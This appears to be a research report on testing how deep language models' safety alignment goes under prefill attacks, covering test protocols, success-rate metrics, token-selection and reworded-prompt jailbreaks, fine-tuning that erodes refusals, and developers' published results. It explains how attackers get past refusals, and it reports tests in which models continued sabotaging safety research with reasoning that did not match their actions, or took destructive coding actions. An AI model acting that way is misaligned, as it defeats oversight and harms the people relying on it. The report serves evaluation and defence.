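Zhang and colleagues also report a recovery rate for reasoning that the models wrote without a forced start, defined as the share of cases in which the guard model flagged the reasoning but the answer was safe. Self-ReSET raised this rate substantially, but the rate depends on the guard's accuracy. In a check against GPT-4o on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, 94.2% of the guard's flags were correct. This percentage is high partly because most of the sample was unsafe. The published error counts imply that the guard missed about 35% of the unsafe pieces and flagged about 30% of the safe ones. If the guard flags safe reasoning and a safe answer follows, the case counts as a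 recovery although the model had nothing to recover from. Such errors would inflate the rate most for a well-trained model, because more of its reasoning is safe.

Neither method's tests start the final answer with harmful text, so the results do not show how deep the models' safety is at that stage.

### A protocol for reasoning models

1. State the reasoning budget: the effort setting, the token limit and whether the limit covers both stages. Struppek and colleagues used the default effort for gpt-oss and a limit of 4,096 tokens for harmful requests. The budget can change the result considerably. For one attack on Qwen3-Next Thinking, the success rate rose from 54.8% to 83.8% when the reasoning ended early.
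2. Report how many outputs hit the limit. If the reasoning uses up the budget, there is no answer to judge, and the tester should not count the missing answer as safe.
3. Run each configuration without a harmful start to get its baseline.
4. Measure one depth curve with the start in the reasoning and another with the start in the answer. For the second, say what reasoning came before the answer, if any.
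5. For the reasoning curve, use both the tested model's own unsafe reasoning and another model's. Go beyond the longest start used in training.
6. Split each output at the marker between the stages and judge the parts separately, leaving out the forced text. Check the judge on reasoning that people have labelled, including some that discusses a harmful request only to decide against it.
7. Record how much harmful information the reasoning contains before the model turns back.
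8. Repeat the test on harmless requests, with ordinary starts and with reasoning that argues for a refusal.

Two separate rates are not enough to show how often a refusal follows harmful reasoning, so the tester should also report the combinations. Here is an example with invented numbers for 100 outputs at one prefill length:

| | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safe reasoning | 40 | 5 |
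| Harmful reasoning | 45 | 10 |

The attack success rate is 15% if only harm in the answer counts and 60% if harm in either the reasoning or the answer counts. Of the 55 outputs with harmful reasoning, 45 ended in a safe answer. Readers can choose the rate that fits how people will use the model.

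## Testing against attackers who adapt

A depth curve made from a fixed set of harmful openings shows how a model does on average over that set, but someone who runs the model on their own machine can try many openings and keep whichever works. They can also reword the request, override the model's choice of tokens or retrain the model. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the model and its defences to choose among these options.

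Let p(x, h) be the chance that the model continues harmfully when request x comes with opening h. A fixed test estimates

average of p(x, h) over the openings in the test set,

while an attacker who searches well gets

maximum of p(x, h) over every opening they can find.

If nine openings out of ten never work and the tenth works 90% of the time, the average success rate is 9%, but an attacker who finds the tenth succeeds 90% of the time. Testing more openings of the same sort makes the average more precise but no closer to the maximum. Finding an opening that works proves that the model is unsafe, but when a search finds none, a different search might still find one.

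### Best-kind and any-kind success

Struppek and colleagues came closer to the maximum with their 23 kinds of prefill. Let S(r, a) be 1 if any of the five versions of kind a works on request r, and 0 otherwise. With N requests, their two measures are

best-kind success = maxₐ (1/N) Σᵣ S(r, a)

any-kind success = (1/N) Σᵣ maxₐ S(r, a).

Best-kind success describes an attacker who uses the same kind of prefill for every request. Any-kind success describes one who tries all 23 kinds on each request. If one kind works on half the requests and another works on the other half, best-kind success is 50% and any-kind success is 100%.

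Any-kind success assumes that the attacker can tell which of the 115 outputs is useful. This is easy when the other outputs are refusals, but harder when many of them look helpful and some are wrong, especially for a novice asking about a technical subject.

Best-kind success is biased slightly upward because the best kind is chosen on the same requests used to score it. If all 23 kinds had a true success rate of 50% and their results varied independently, the highest score on 179 requests would still be about 57%. Choosing the best kind on half the requests and scoring it on the other half would remove the bias.

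### The matched baseline

Almost any model can look vulnerable if it is attacked enough times. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 115 attempts, that chance is 68.5% when p = 1% and 99.7% when p = 5%, whether or not the attempts use a prefill.

Struppek and colleagues therefore calculated both measures for their 115 attempts without a prefill as well. For best-kind success, they divided these responses into 23 groups of five and took the best group, so the baseline benefits from lucky selection too. These are the results for six large models on the ClearHarm requests:

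| Model | Best group of five, no prefill | Best kind of prefill | Any of 115 attempts, no prefill | Any kind of prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 53.6% | 96.1% | 83.2% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 73.7% | 16.2% | 96.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, answer stage | 14.5% | 90.5% | 29.6% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 91.6% | 8.9% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 87.2% | 7.3% | 97.2% |
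| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 0.6% | 75.4% |

Any-kind success is close to 100% for every model except Qwen3-Next Thinking, and most of these models have a baseline low enough that prefilling must be responsible. DeepSeek-R1 is the exception because its baseline is high. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an even higher baseline, at 93.3% without a prefill and 98.3% with one. Without the baseline for comparison, the 98.3% would look like a severe weakness to prefilling in particular. Best-kind success separates the two conditions better for this model, at 67.0% without a prefill and 93.3% with one, because it is further from 100%.

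The formula for repeated attempts can be badly wrong if requests differ in difficulty. Kimi-K2-Thinking produced harmful output on 7.8% of requests in its best group of five attempts. If every request had the same chance of success per attempt, about 85% of requests would produce harmful output at least once in 115 attempts. The actual figure was 8.9%, because the harmful outputs came repeatedly from the same few requests.

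*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by giving each request i its own success probability θᵢ. For K requests, the expected success rate after N independent attempts is then

ASR@N = (1/K) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − θᵢ)ᴺ].

An average success rate of 5% per attempt could mean that every request has a 5% chance, in which case 99.7% of requests would succeed at least once in 115 attempts. It could also mean that one request in twenty always succeeds and the others never do, in which case the figure stays at 5% however many times the attacker tries. The paper estimates ASR@N from fewer than N attempts on each request. This saves computation but can miss rare successes, since a request with a 1% chance per attempt will show no success in ten attempts about 90% of the time.

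### Model size

Larger models were not generally harder to attack with prefills. The any-kind success rate on the Llama 3 Instruct models was between 96.6% and 98.3% at every size from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Within the Llama 3.1 generation, larger models were better at refusing a repeated request without a prefill, and the baseline success rate fell from 93.3% at 8 billion parameters to 81.0% at 70 billion and 67.0% at 405 billion. This gave them almost no extra protection when the attacker wrote the start of the response.

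The Qwen3-2507 Thinking models got worse with size, with any-kind success rising from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion. In most other families, any-kind success was too close to 100% to show much difference between sizes. Best-kind success leaves more room for differences but shows no steady trend with size. For the original Qwen3 models, with the prefill in the reasoning, it fell from 81.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 55.3% at 14 billion, then returned to 81.6% at 32 billion.

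### Openings written for one model

Even any-kind success covers only a fixed list of 23 kinds of prefill, none of them designed for a particular model. When these prefills were placed in the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, any-kind success was only 25.1%. Struppek and colleagues then studied how the model reasoned about borderline requests outside the test set and wrote one kind of prefill in the same style, which succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

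The researchers achieved this without extensive prompt engineering. A modest amount of knowledge about the model helped far more than 115 attempts without it.

### Choosing less likely tokens

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also override its choice of token at each step after the prefill. Vega and Singh tested this in *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (ICML 2026). An attacker who ignored refusal tokens and chose among the 20 most likely tokens at each step could extract harmful content even from models with recovery training.

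This is possible because training can make a token much less likely without moving it far down the ranking. Suppose that before training, the most likely next token continues the harmful answer and has a probability of 60%. After training, a refusal token has a probability of 97% and the harmful token has 2%, so the harmful token is still the second most likely.

Ordinary sampling would almost never get past several positions in a row where a refusal token is very likely. If a refusal token has a 97% probability at each of ten steps, the chance of sampling a different token every time is less than one in a quadrillion, but an attacker who picks the tokens can avoid the refusal with only ten choices.

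A low attack success rate under ordinary sampling therefore means that the model usually recovers under those conditions, but an attacker who selects tokens differently may still obtain the harmful answer. The definition from Qi and colleagues has the same limitation. It requires the rest of a harmful answer to have a low probability, but a model can meet that requirement even if every token of the answer is among the 20 most likely at its position.

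Measuring depth from the single most likely output is weaker still. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that decoding at temperature 0 hides any harmful outputs that are less likely. It lists several less restrictive settings and describes the last, an attacker-guided search, as an upper bound on the harmful behaviour someone could reach. That would be true of an exhaustive search, but a real search can miss harmful outputs, so its success rate is a lower bound.

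Vega and Singh also propose a remedy: limiting how much attention the model pays to the harmful prefill during training. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Against the token-choosing attacker, the remedy reduced the mean StrongREJECT score, which measures how harmful and useful the answers are, by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open models. That is the largest reduction rather than a typical one, and the ratio does not show how much harm remains, since a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 and a fall from 0.047 to 0.010 would both be reductions by a factor of 4.7.

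Testers with access to token probabilities can check for this weakness without running an attack. They can feed the model a known harmful answer and record the rank and probability of each token. Most tokens in any fluent text rank fairly high, so testers should also measure harmless answers of similar length for comparison. If the ranks are about the same in both, training has made the harmful answer less likely, but someone who chooses the tokens could still produce it. Low ranks for the harmful answer are less conclusive, because the attacker could use a different wording.

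### Rewording the request

Many attacks change the request rather than the answer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang and colleagues ran four automated attacks of this kind on two models, before and after recovery training. GCG adds an optimised string, while the other three search for persuasive wording. The table gives attack success rates on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Attack | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-9B, recovery training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B, recovery training |
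|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 56% | 18% | 72% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 92% | 94% | 58% | 2% |
| PAIR | 70% | 60% | 18% | 6% |
| TAP | 88% | 78% | 40% | 6% |
| Average | 76.5% | 62.5% | 47.0% | 12.0% |

Recovery training did not help Gemma-2-9B against AutoDAN. The attack's success rate rose from 92% to 94%, a difference of one request, and on the 100 requests in JailbreakBench it was 76% with and without the training. The same model refused about 90% of the time after a 100-token harmful opening, so a model can do well on a prefill test and still fail almost completely against a prompt attack.

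The improvement against GCG is easier to explain because GCG searches for a string that makes the model start its answer with a word such as "Sure", and recovery training teaches the model to switch to a refusal after such a start. A persuasive prompt may instead change how the model interprets the request, which would make it less likely to switch to a refusal.

Llama-2-7B fits this explanation less well, because AutoDAN's success rate against it fell from 58% to 2%. Part of that drop may come from the model refusing more requests in general, since Zhang and colleagues report that recovery training also made it refuse more harmless ones. Xu and colleagues used a different form of recovery training, and AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-2-Chat hardly changed. Resistance to reworded requests has to be measured for each model rather than inferred from a depth curve.

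When testers compare a model before and after training, they should repeat the whole search for attack prompts on the trained version. Prompts optimised for the original may fail on the trained version only because they were not optimised for it.

Struppek and colleagues leave combining prefills with reworded requests to later work. They also leave open what happens when an attacker adds another prefill after the model has refused. The random insertion test, which puts harmful text inside a refusal, covers only a small part of that second case.

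### Changing the weights

A model can lose its depth without being attacked. In the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B, 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning cut refusals at 100 tokens from 90% to 10%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of training conflict, because instruction data rewards smooth continuations while recovery training rewards abrupt stops. A developer adapting the model for customer service could accidentally undo its recovery training, and an ordinary refusal test might not reveal the loss.

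The harmfulness probe from the same paper lasted much longer. After 1,000 steps of the same harmless fine-tuning, it still stopped over 99% of answers with a 100-token harmful opening. But it became much less reliable against AutoDAN, whose success rate on Gemma-2-9B with the probe running rose from 2% before fine-tuning to 34% after 100 steps and 44% after 1,000. The prefill test alone would not have shown this decline.

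### What happened when researchers retested defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Ten of the 12 defences targeted prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document or web page that the model reads. The other two targeted jailbreaks. One was Circuit Breakers, which trains the model to resist harmful requests, and an adapted attack beat it on 100% of the HarmBench requests tested. None of the defences was recovery training, and the attacks changed what the model read instead of prefilling its answer. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about depth, but strong evidence that a low success rate on a fixed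 set of attacks is a poor guide to what a determined attacker can do. For example, the reported success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign was 2% on a fixed benchmark and 96% under an adapted search.

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes candidate inputs, scores the model's responses, and uses the most promising inputs to propose better ones. Software can run this loop using gradients, reinforcement learning or a search in which a language model suggests changes, and people can run it by hand. Nasr and colleagues found gradient methods unreliable on language models and generally recommend the others.

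They also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On a selected subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded every time. Hundreds of people had many more chances to find an attack, so this is not a comparison of one person with one search, but it does mean that the automated search missed some attacks.

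### Stating access, knowledge and budget

An attack success rate against an adaptive attacker means little without a description of that attacker. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: full access to the weights and internal states, access to the model's outputs and token probabilities, and access to the generated text alone. A depth test must also specify whether the attacker can prefill the answer and whether they can choose individual tokens. The level of access alone doesn't determine either, since some commercial services have accepted prefills while revealing nothing about the model's internal states.

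An attacker's knowledge of the defence can matter as much as access. MELON, a defence against prompt injection, uses a hidden second run of the model to detect injected instructions. Attackers using a search succeeded 76% of the time when they knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when they had full knowledge of it. For a model with recovery training, the tester should say whether the attacker knows the longest opening used in training and the form of the refusals. Assuming that the attacker knows both is safest, because papers and model descriptions often include these details.

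Reports often leave the attack budget vague. The original GCG attack runs 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for one 20-token string. The reinforcement-learning attack that Nasr and colleagues used ran 32 sessions of five rounds for each target, or 160 exchanges. Both are "optimised attacks", but GCG makes 1,600 times as many queries. A useful budget statement gives the number of attempts per request, the queries spent on optimisation, the computing time and any hours of human work.

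Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should not limit the attacker's computation when checking whether a defence works at all. They would not count a defence as secure if an attacker with a cluster of GPUs could break it in 24 hours. A developer deciding what to release may also want to know how much effort an attack takes. Testers can answer both questions by running as many attempts as their budget allows and plotting attack success against the number of attempts.

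### How to tell when a search was too weak

If an attack finds nothing, the model may be robust or the search may be poor. Several checks help to distinguish these:

- **Run the search on a model known to be weak.** The version without recovery training is a natural choice. A search that also fails there says nothing about the trained model.
- **Look at the end of the budget curve.** If success is still rising at the last attempt, the search stopped too early. A flat curve is better evidence, but it may only mean that this method has run out of ideas.
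- **Compare attackers with different access.** Someone who can choose tokens can always accept the model's own choices, so they should do at least as well as someone who can't. If they do worse, the search is at fault.
- **Try something simple.** A search that loses to a handful of standard prefills, or to a colleague working by hand for an afternoon, is too weak.
- **Calculate what zero successes can rule out.** With no successes in 115 independent attempts on a request, the chance per attempt could still be as high as 2.6% at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to further attempts of the same kind and not to a new method.

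A search can also appear stronger than it is. Because it keeps whatever the judge scores highly, it may find harmless outputs that fool the judge. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason. For a long search, a tester should at least have people read the winning output for each request.

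## What current benchmarks and developers' safety reports capture

The best-known safety benchmarks are sets of harmful requests. A tester submits each request, lets the model write a complete answer and judges it. The score describes the model at k = 0, the first point on a depth curve. Of the seven benchmarks below, only C2-Eval includes harmful prefills of different lengths in its procedure. Researchers who wanted to measure depth with the other six had to add the prefills and decide how to score the results.

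| Benchmark | Its own procedure | Examples of researchers who added harmful starts | Prefill lengths | Recovery scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Complete answers | Zhang and colleagues | Up to 2,500 tokens | Only as refusal phrases |
| HarmBench | Complete answers | *Fail-Closed Alignment* | 5 to 25 tokens | No |
| JailbreakBench | Complete answers | Zhang and colleagues | Up to 2,500 tokens | Only as refusal phrases |
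| StrongREJECT | Complete answers | Zhang and colleagues | Up to 2,500 tokens | Only as refusal phrases |
| | | Struppek and colleagues | Not varied systematically | No |
| HEx-PHI | Complete answers | Qi and colleagues | 5 to 40 tokens | No |
| | | Zhang and colleagues | Up to 2,500 tokens | Only as refusal phrases |
| ClearHarm | Complete answers | Struppek and colleagues | Not varied systematically | No |
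| C2-Eval | Continuations of harmful starts | None needed | 10 to 80 tokens | Yes, in the first 32 tokens |

Readers can tell little about what a score means from the benchmark's name. On the same ClearHarm requests, the success rate for gpt-oss-120b ranged from 0.6% to 100%, depending on the prefill and the stage of the output.

Tests that cover many models tend to cover few prefill lengths. The FAR.AI study by Struppek and colleagues is the largest on prefills, but they leave a systematic analysis of prefill length to future work. They also point out that most earlier prefill studies tested only a few models and a few kinds of opening. One of these, from 2026, used a single kind of opening on three small or outdated models.

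C2-Eval varies the length, but its published scores are for older models. Xu and colleagues limited it to open-weight models because many closed models, such as GPT-4, restrict control over the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

### Conflicting results for Llama-2-7B-Chat

In two of these tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat had to continue from the first ten tokens of a harmful answer. Xu and colleagues found that it corrected itself in 66.6% of continuations, and Qi and colleagues found harmful output 51.5% of the time. These rates add up to 118.1%, so if they described the same continuations, at least 18.1% would have to be both corrected and harmful.

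Some of the responses that C2-Eval counts as corrected are quite likely ones that GPT-4 would grade as harmful. If a model warns the reader within 32 tokens and then gives the harmful answer anyway, C2-Eval would count a correction, but GPT-4 could give the whole answer the highest harm grade. Harmful answers can also run far beyond the window that C2-Eval examines. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the final answers of the gpt-oss models, the harmful responses averaged 1,754 tokens, so 32 tokens would be less than 2% of the average response.

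The known errors of C2-Eval's judge, a 14.6% rate of false corrections and a 15.4% rate of missed ones, make the disagreement larger. Adjusting for both gives a recovery rate of

(0.666 − 0.146) / (1 − 0.154 − 0.146) = 74.3%,

which raises the minimum overlap to about 26%. This adjustment is rough, since the error rates come from only 100 decisions and may be different for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Qi and colleagues' threshold probably doesn't help either. They counted only the highest of five harm grades, and a lower threshold would have given them more harmful answers to reconcile with the corrections.

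The openings of the harmful answers could explain much of the difference. Llama-family models wrote the answers in C2-Eval, and in at least one of those answers the first ten tokens only agree to help. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the answers that Qi and colleagues used. If more of its answers name the topic within ten tokens, a model may be less likely to refuse after them. In the FAR.AI study, naming the topic in a one-sentence agreement raised the average success rate by 27.5 points. That study tested newer models, but it shows that a small change in the opening can have an effect as large as the difference here.

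### The wider gap for Llama 3

The conflict is much sharper for Llama-3-Instruct 8B. Xu and colleagues report that it corrected itself in 96.35% of continuations after ten tokens, and almost as often on average across all lengths. But the prefill attack by Xie and colleagues succeeded 86.8% of the time on the same model, and *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* reports similar success rates for Llama3-8B. Zhang and colleagues also found that refusals collapsed in several models after 25 tokens.

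Not every high attack success rate contradicts C2-Eval. For Llama 3 Instruct models of different sizes, Struppek and colleagues found any-kind success between 96.6% and 98.3%, but that measure counts a request if any of 115 attempts works. Suppose a model recovers 96.35% of the time and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one failure in 115 attempts is then

1 − 0.9635¹¹⁵ = 98.6%.

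A model could therefore recover almost every time and still have an any-kind success rate near 100%.

Best-kind success is harder to reconcile, because it allows only five attempts per request. Under the same assumptions, five attempts would succeed on 17% of requests, but the actual figure for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 93.3%. Choosing the best of 23 kinds favours the attacker, but luck in that choice could not produce a difference this large. The strongest openings must work far better on this model than the C2-Eval openings did on its predecessor.

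Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also did badly without a harmful start. In its best group of five plain attempts, at least one response was harmful for 67.0% of requests, so at least 13.4% of the responses in that group were harmful. On C2-Eval, Llama-3-Instruct failed to correct itself in under 4% of continuations, even after a forced harmful start. Something other than prefilling must explain part of this difference, such as the requests, the scoring or the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1.

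The tests give opposite safety rankings for Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 3 scored about 35 points higher on C2-Eval, but the attack by Xie and colleagues succeeded nearly three times as often against it. Not counting corrections that are followed by more harmful content could lower both models' recovery rates, but it would reverse their order only if it lowered Llama 3's rate much more. That could happen if Llama 3 often begins with a warning and then complies. The rankings could also differ because Llama 3 is unusually weak against the openings that Xie and colleagues used.

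The template error that reopens the model's turn could also be the cause, but Xu and colleagues describe the correct format, with the harmful text directly after the marker that opens the model's turn. Checking the exact input that reached Llama 3 would show whether the error occurred.

The published evidence separates some of these explanations better than others:

| Possible cause | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama 3 |
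|---|---|---|
| Model version | Not a cause, since both tests used the same model | Cannot explain the result from Xie and colleagues, who tested the same release |
| Requests and harmful text | Plausible, but they changed together with the scoring | Plausible, but they changed together with the scoring |
| Scoring window | Recovery rose further with 256 tokens, but nobody measured relapse | No comparison of windows |
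| Judge | Adjusting for known errors widens the gap | The same adjustment gives an impossible score above 100% |

A fairly small experiment could separate the remaining explanations. Researchers would run both models on both sets of openings, let them finish every answer, and have each judge read the first 32 tokens and then the whole answer. Any disagreement about identical continuations would come from the judge or from how much of the answer it read. If the judges agreed about identical continuations but the two sets still gave different results, the cause would be the requests or the harmful text.

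### Anthropic's prefill tests

Anyone can measure the depth of safety alignment in an open-weight model, but for a closed model the public depends much more on what its developer reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) covers the safety and capabilities of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional classifiers that detect risky requests and pass them to another model. Most of the alignment tests used Mythos 5 without those safeguards, so they measure the model rather than the whole system.

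The report distinguishes two kinds of prefill:

- **A partial-turn prefill** is an unfinished answer that the model must continue, as in the depth tests described so far.
- **A full-turn prefill** puts one or more complete harmful answers into the earlier conversation, as if the model had written them. The model then begins a new answer.

Anthropic scores susceptibility to full-turn prefills as part of an automated audit. An investigator model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversations based on about 1,450 scenario descriptions. Two investigators each work through the scenarios, for about 2,900 investigations per tested model. A judge model scores the behaviour from 1 to 10, where higher is worse. It gives a prefill score only if the investigator used a prefill, so that score may be based on fewer than 2,900 investigations.

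Mythos 5 scored about the same as the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, and worse than Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that it is somewhat more vulnerable to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models and more willing to continue misaligned actions that it supposedly began. The company does not consider this entirely new or actively dangerous.

An ordinary safety test could easily have missed the difference. On one set of harmful requests about elections, all four models gave harmless responses 100% of the time when the tester used the API without a system prompt. Claude Sonnet 5's results are similarly split. Anthropic reports that it did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, including resistance to misuse, but was slightly more susceptible to prefilling.

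A full-turn test gives only limited evidence about depth, because the model gets a new turn after the harmful text. Zhang and colleagues found that a new turn can restore refusals in Claude Sonnet 4 that a prefill had nearly eliminated. A model could therefore do well on a full-turn test and still continue most unfinished harmful answers. Anthropic calls the partial-turn technique more powerful.

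The score also combines scenarios in which the investigator may supply different amounts and kinds of harmful text. It can show which models are more susceptible on average, but not how susceptibility changes with prefill length.

### Continuing harmful actions

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a different continuation test on a pre-release version of Mythos 5. It gave models the record of an AI agent that had already begun to compromise safety research, and checked whether they actively continued. Anthropic published the results:

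| Model | Continued compromising the research |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 14% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% |

Mythos 5 never compromised the research in the institute's tests without such a record. As with harmful answers, a test that starts from the beginning would have shown no difference between a model that continues one time in seven and one that almost never does.

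The institute also compared the models' reasoning with their actions in cases where they continued and the supplied record included reasoning. The two did not match in 69% of these cases for Mythos 5, which the institute describes as covert behaviour. The figure was 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and 0% for Opus 4.8. Because Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview rarely continued, their percentages are probably based on far fewer cases.

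Nobody knows how well these rates predict behaviour in ordinary use, where a model may never encounter a record of having already sabotaged its work. The tested models could also tell the evaluation from real use when the institute asked them to. But the institute takes the result seriously because a model might begin a harmful action after misunderstanding the user, or a small violation might grow into a larger one. A model that tends to continue what it has started would then be harder to stop.

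This is recovery in a broad sense, measured in actions rather than tokens. The institute reports one rate per model, so the results don't show whether the rate depends on how far the sabotage has gone. Testers could measure this by cutting the same record off after one, two, five and ten harmful actions.

Anthropic also tested for destructive behaviour in coding, such as deleting files or changing a production database without permission. Its researchers took real sessions in which Claude models had done such things, cut each session off just before the destructive action and let each tested model continue for up to eight actions. Mythos 5 was destructive about as often as Mythos Preview and more often than Opus 4.8.

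Because the sessions are cut before the harm, this experiment tests whether the model starts the destructive action. Cutting the same sessions just after the action would test whether the model recovers. In earlier experiments of this kind, models were more likely to be destructive when they continued their own sessions, because the researchers had selected sessions in which that same model went wrong. For Mythos 5, they used sessions from several models and averaged the results. A depth test that prefills each model's own harmful answers could have the same bias.

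### Comparisons between developers

The automated audit is designed for Claude models, so its scores do not show how Claude compares with other companies' models. For that comparison, Anthropic includes results from Petri 3.0, an open-source tool that runs similar audits on models from many developers. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs, the nonprofit that maintains Petri, ran it on 173 scenarios.

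The published comparison measures misaligned behaviour, stated awareness of being tested, cooperation with misuse, deception of the user, flattery, and encouragement of delusions. It does not measure prefill susceptibility separately, so Mythos 5's good results do not show how the depth of its safety alignment compares with that of other companies' models.

The June results also predate Anthropic's two current models, which the company released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Changing a model's weights can change the depth of its safety alignment, so the scores for Mythos 5 may not apply to Mythos 5.2.

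### Who can still prefill a closed model

Outside researchers could once partly measure the depth of safety alignment in Claude models through the public API by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's answer. According to Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, prefilling was available only when extended thinking, the separate reasoning stage, was off. Researchers therefore could not use it to test the reasoning stage or an answer that followed reasoning.

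Since Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic has generally not let outside users prefill the assistant message. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, prefilling returns an error in Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as it did in Fable 5.1. Reasoning is also always on in these models, so even the older kind of test would no longer fit them.

Full-turn prefills have become more complicated too. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check on the blocks in which the API returns a model's reasoning. The user has to send each block back with the same system prompt, tools and messages that produced it, or the API returns an error. The check applies to every account using Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 and, for several other models, to accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic introduced it to stop people from extracting the reasoning to train other models.

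A tester who rewrites an earlier answer to make it harmful can have the affected reasoning blocks removed so that the request goes through. But the conversation then differs from the original in both the rewritten answer and the missing reasoning. The announced change does not forbid testers from inserting complete answers without reasoning. Supplying harmful reasoning is harder because Anthropic encrypts the reasoning blocks.

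Other services may allow prefilling. Struppek and colleagues wrote in 2026 that several providers' APIs supported it. Support can depend on the model, its host and the reasoning setting, so a tester needs to check the exact combination. An API may also accept the request but close the assistant's turn, which the half-sentence test described earlier will usually reveal.

Blocking prefills makes a closed model safer against this attack, since ordinary users can no longer force it to continue a harmful start. But the restriction doesn't change the model's own tendencies, and it makes them harder for outsiders to measure. Zhang and colleagues could run their sweep on Claude Sonnet 4 because it still accepted prefills. Repeating it on Fable 5.2 would require special access from Anthropic.

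Developers can give outside evaluators access to prefills without restoring the feature for everyone. For part of its work on Mythos 5, the UK AI Security Institute used a non-public API that gave it the probabilities of certain output tokens, which it used to make its test environments more realistic. Similar access to prefills and to the probabilities of recovery tokens would let an outside evaluator measure a depth curve for a closed model without its weights.

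## How to report depth

A depth curve with 13 prefill lengths contains 13 rates, and people comparing several models will want to reduce each curve to one number. Any such number leaves out information that can change the conclusion, so a report should show the whole curve first, then the number.

For example, Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat to refuse after 50-token harmful starts. Llama-3.1 had a lower attack success rate than Llama-2 at 25 and 50 tokens, but a higher one at 75 and 100. Averaged over all four lengths, the rate was 13.8% for Llama-3.1 and 11.7% for Llama-2. Over the two shorter lengths, it was 2.8% for Llama-3.1 and 6.4% for Llama-2. A tester who stopped at 50 tokens would therefore rank the two models in the opposite order from one who continued to 100.

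A single rate at one length can also mislead. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, a rate measured at 100 tokens would not have revealed how often the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B failed at 500. The curve also helps readers catch mistakes. A flat line at 96% from the first token to the last might make a reader suspect that the template had reopened the model's turn, while an average recovery rate of 96% would look like a good result.

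### Candidates for a single number

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat at 5, 10, 20 and 40 tokens, before and after recovery training. This table shows six ways to reduce their results to a single number.

| Summary number | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the four lengths | 51.7% | 3.4% |
| Average by area, logarithmic length scale | 52.4% | 3.3% |
| Average by area, linear length scale | 54.4% | 3.6% |
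| Length at which half the answers are harmful | About 9 tokens | Over 40 tokens |
| Worst tested point | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Deepest tested k with a rate of 5% or less up to that point | 0 tokens | At least 40 tokens |

The mean is the easiest to calculate, but it depends on which lengths the tester chose. Adding the k = 0 baseline would lower the original model's mean from 51.7% to about 41%.

The area under the curve depends less on the choice of lengths. The tester joins neighbouring points with straight lines, finds the area underneath and divides by the width:

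average = Σᵢ ½(yᵢ + yᵢ₊₁)(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ) / (x_last − x_first),

where y is the attack success rate and x is either k or its logarithm. On a linear scale, the stretch from 20 to 40 tokens gets 57% of the weight. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling gets a third. The logarithmic version suits a curve that changes most at the start, but it has to leave out k = 0, which has no logarithm.

The half-harm length is in tokens, so it sounds most like a depth. For the original model, the rate passes 50% between 5 and 10 tokens, and a straight line between those points gives

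5 + 5 × (50 − 42.1) / (51.5 − 42.1) = 9.2 tokens.

This half-harm length is much less precise than it looks, because the curve is nearly flat around 50%. Moving every point up or down by 5.4 percentage points, the margin of error at that rate, would put it anywhere from about 6 to 18 tokens. If every rate were 8 points lower, the model would have no half-harm length in the tested range, even though it would still give harmful answers to 49% of requests at 40 tokens.

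For the recovery-trained model, "over 40" reflects only where the testing stopped. Zhang and colleagues applied the same kind of training to Gemma-2-9B, and their results suggest the limit could be a few hundred tokens, although they counted refusal phrases instead of harmful answers.

The worst point, the highest rate at any tested length, applies to an attacker who can choose the length of the opening. It tends to be slightly too high because chance has often raised the highest of several noisy rates. Adding longer openings to the test can raise it but never lower it.

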